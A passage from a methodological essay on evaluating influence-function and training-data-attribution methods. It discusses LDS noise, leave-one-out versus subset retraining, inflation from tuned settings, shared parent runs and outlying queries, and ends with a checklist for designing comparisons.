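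*dattri* (2024), a paper on the software library of that name, separates these two sources of variation for small image networks trained from scratch. In one test, the researchers computed scores from five separately trained models and checked them against the same retrained models. In the other, they kept the scores fixed and used five different sets of training subsets. Both kinds of variation were small, except for methods with an LDS near zero. The error bars show standard errors, so the spread between individual repeats is about 2.2 times as large as the bars. Even so, the results are evidence against the LDS being unreliable in general.

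The large variation may instead come from using one run per subset and from giving the retrained models much less training than the model used to compute the scores.

Kreer and colleagues could test this without new training if all five repeats drew on the same pool of images. They would score each of the five checkpoints against each of the five sets of retrained models, giving 25 LDS values. If the values vary mainly by checkpoint, the remedy is to average influence scores over several checkpoints. If they vary mainly by set, the experiment needs more retrained models.

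Until then, the agreement within seeds supports comparing the methods with each other, but not relying on the absolute size of their scores.

### Would a thousand leave-one-out runs be better?

One proposal from a forum discussion of the BIF is to drop the LDS and train about a thousand models, each with one training example left out. This is appealing because influence functions describe small changes. The proposal's estimated cost is about $1,000, using a very fast recipe for a GPT-2-sized model.

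Removing a single example has a small effect that is hard to measure above the noise. If effects add, training on random halves of n examples produces n/4 times as much signal variance as removing one example at a time. The GPT-2 fine-tuning set had 4,656 sequences, so switching from random halves to single removals cuts the signal variance by a factor of 1,164 and raises the ratio of noise variance to signal variance from 0.39 to about 450. With one run per removed example and a fresh seed each time, the correlation for a perfect estimate would be capped at about 0.05. The standard error over 1,000 examples is 0.03, so for a single query, a perfect estimate would be hard to distinguish from a useless one. Raising the cap back to 0.85 would take more than a thousand runs for each example.

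Measurements on small networks point the same way. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers from scratch on only 150 digits or 500 photographs, and tested whether each leave-one-out effect stood out from the noise. The average p-values were:

| Training images | Random starting parameters | Fixed start, random data order |
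|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Pure noise would give an average p-value of about 0.5. Fixing the starting parameters, as fine-tuning does, made the effects easy to detect for the digits but not for the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also found that estimates can be much more stable than the effects they are meant to predict. One such estimate, the cosine between two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 for the digits with random starting parameters. Agreement between repeated influence scores therefore doesn't prove that they are right.

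*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares measured leave-one-out effects between training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters, data order or batch size. The average correlations were at most 0.15. When only the starting parameters differed, they were at most 0.043, which implies a cap of about 0.2 on the correlation between predicted effects and effects measured once.

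Using the same seed with and without the example removes much of the noise. *LoRIF* describes a test that does this with small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 1,024 sequences. The researchers picked 50 examples at random before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each omitted a different one of the chosen examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each seed, they kept the starting parameters and the rest of every batch the same. They averaged each example's effect over the seeds.

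Scores from two influence methods, computed after training and averaged over the 50 full-data models, had correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. The test shows that leave-one-out comparisons can work on a small dataset. Its intervals, about 0.012 on either side, are less convincing because they resample only the 487 queries, not the examples. A single correlation near zero over 50 examples has a standard error of 0.14, and a different set of 50 could shift many queries' correlations in the same direction.

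For fine-tuning on thousands of examples, it is better to train twice on each of 500 subsets than to use the same thousand runs to leave out one example at a time. At GPT-2's noise level, the correlation would be capped at about 0.91 if each subset were a random half of the data. Removing only 5% of the data would lower the cap to about 0.70 but test a much smaller change. Leave-one-out runs make more sense when the dataset is tiny or when single examples, such as the only document that states a fact, have unusually large effects.

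### Tuned settings, shared parent runs and outlying queries

Reporting the best score from many settings inflates the result. If 20 settings had no predictive value and their LDS estimates had independent standard errors of 0.045, the best would still score 0.08 on average. The inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring settings share much of their error, but it matters for a score as low as the BIF's 0.110, which was the best from a wide search.

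Several results from one parent run can also look like independent confirmations. In *MathaMAGICal*, the high scores for four windows of the 152M model all came from the same run. The 48 subsets per window make each score precise for that run, but they don't show whether another run would give the same scores. Four windows from four separate runs would be much stronger evidence.

Each of those scores is a median over eight queries, so three of the eight could have scored zero without changing the median. An average can also hide low scores. If a fifth of the queries score 0.90 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.22, almost the same as EK-FAC's score on Pythia-14M. The estimate would then be excellent for a few queries, perhaps near-duplicates of training texts, and useless for most. But the standard deviation over queries would be 0.34, far above the 0.125 reported for EK-FAC, so the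 Pythia-14M scores probably weren't split this way.

Outliers distort the result more when researchers pool all the queries into one correlation. A single query whose loss changes 100 times as much as the others can then determine the result. A histogram of each query's correlation, with the text of the queries that have the highest and lowest correlations, shows both problems.

### Checklist for reading or planning a comparison

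| Point to check | In a published comparison | In a new comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Is it fine-tuning, and did the researchers compute the scores before or after it? | Use the checkpoint that will be available in practice |
| Direction | Does the correlation run across subsets for each query, or across queries? | Compute it across subsets, and give any other version its own name |
| Seed noise | How many runs per subset, and what cap does that imply? | Train at least twice on each subset and report the cap |
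| Subsets | Is the score large compared with 1/√(n − 1)? | Use 100 or more independent subsets if possible |
| Queries | Do the queries test different things or one shared skill? | Measure how strongly their predictions and losses correlate |
| Interval | What do the error bars describe? | Resample both subsets and queries, and give an interval for the difference between methods |
| Checkpoints | Do all the scores come from one trained model? | Repeat with several, and average the same number for each method |
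| Tuning | Did the researchers choose settings using the reported score? | Tune all the methods on separate subsets and queries |
| Parent runs | How many separate training runs support the claim? | Start from several runs, or limit the claim to one |
| Outliers | Could a few queries account for the average? | Show the whole distribution |
| Raw results | Can a reader recompute the score? | Publish the subsets, losses and predictions |
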